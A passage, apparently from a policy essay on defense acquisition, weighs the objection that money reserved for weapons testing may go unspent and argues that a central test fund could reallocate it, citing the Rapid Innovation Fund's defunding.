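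The last common objection is that reserved money may go unspent. Prototypes run late, ranges close for bad weather, and research money expires after two years. A program that has to reserve $3 million for a test it is not ready to run may lose the money or rush into a poor test to avoid losing it. A central fund handles this better because it can give the money to another program whose system is ready. Even so, a fund that regularly ended the year with money left over would attract budget cuts. The Rapid Innovation Fund lost its funding after nine years despite a fairly good record of getting products to troops. A test fund would have a harder time proving its worth, because its best results would often be decisions not to buy a product.
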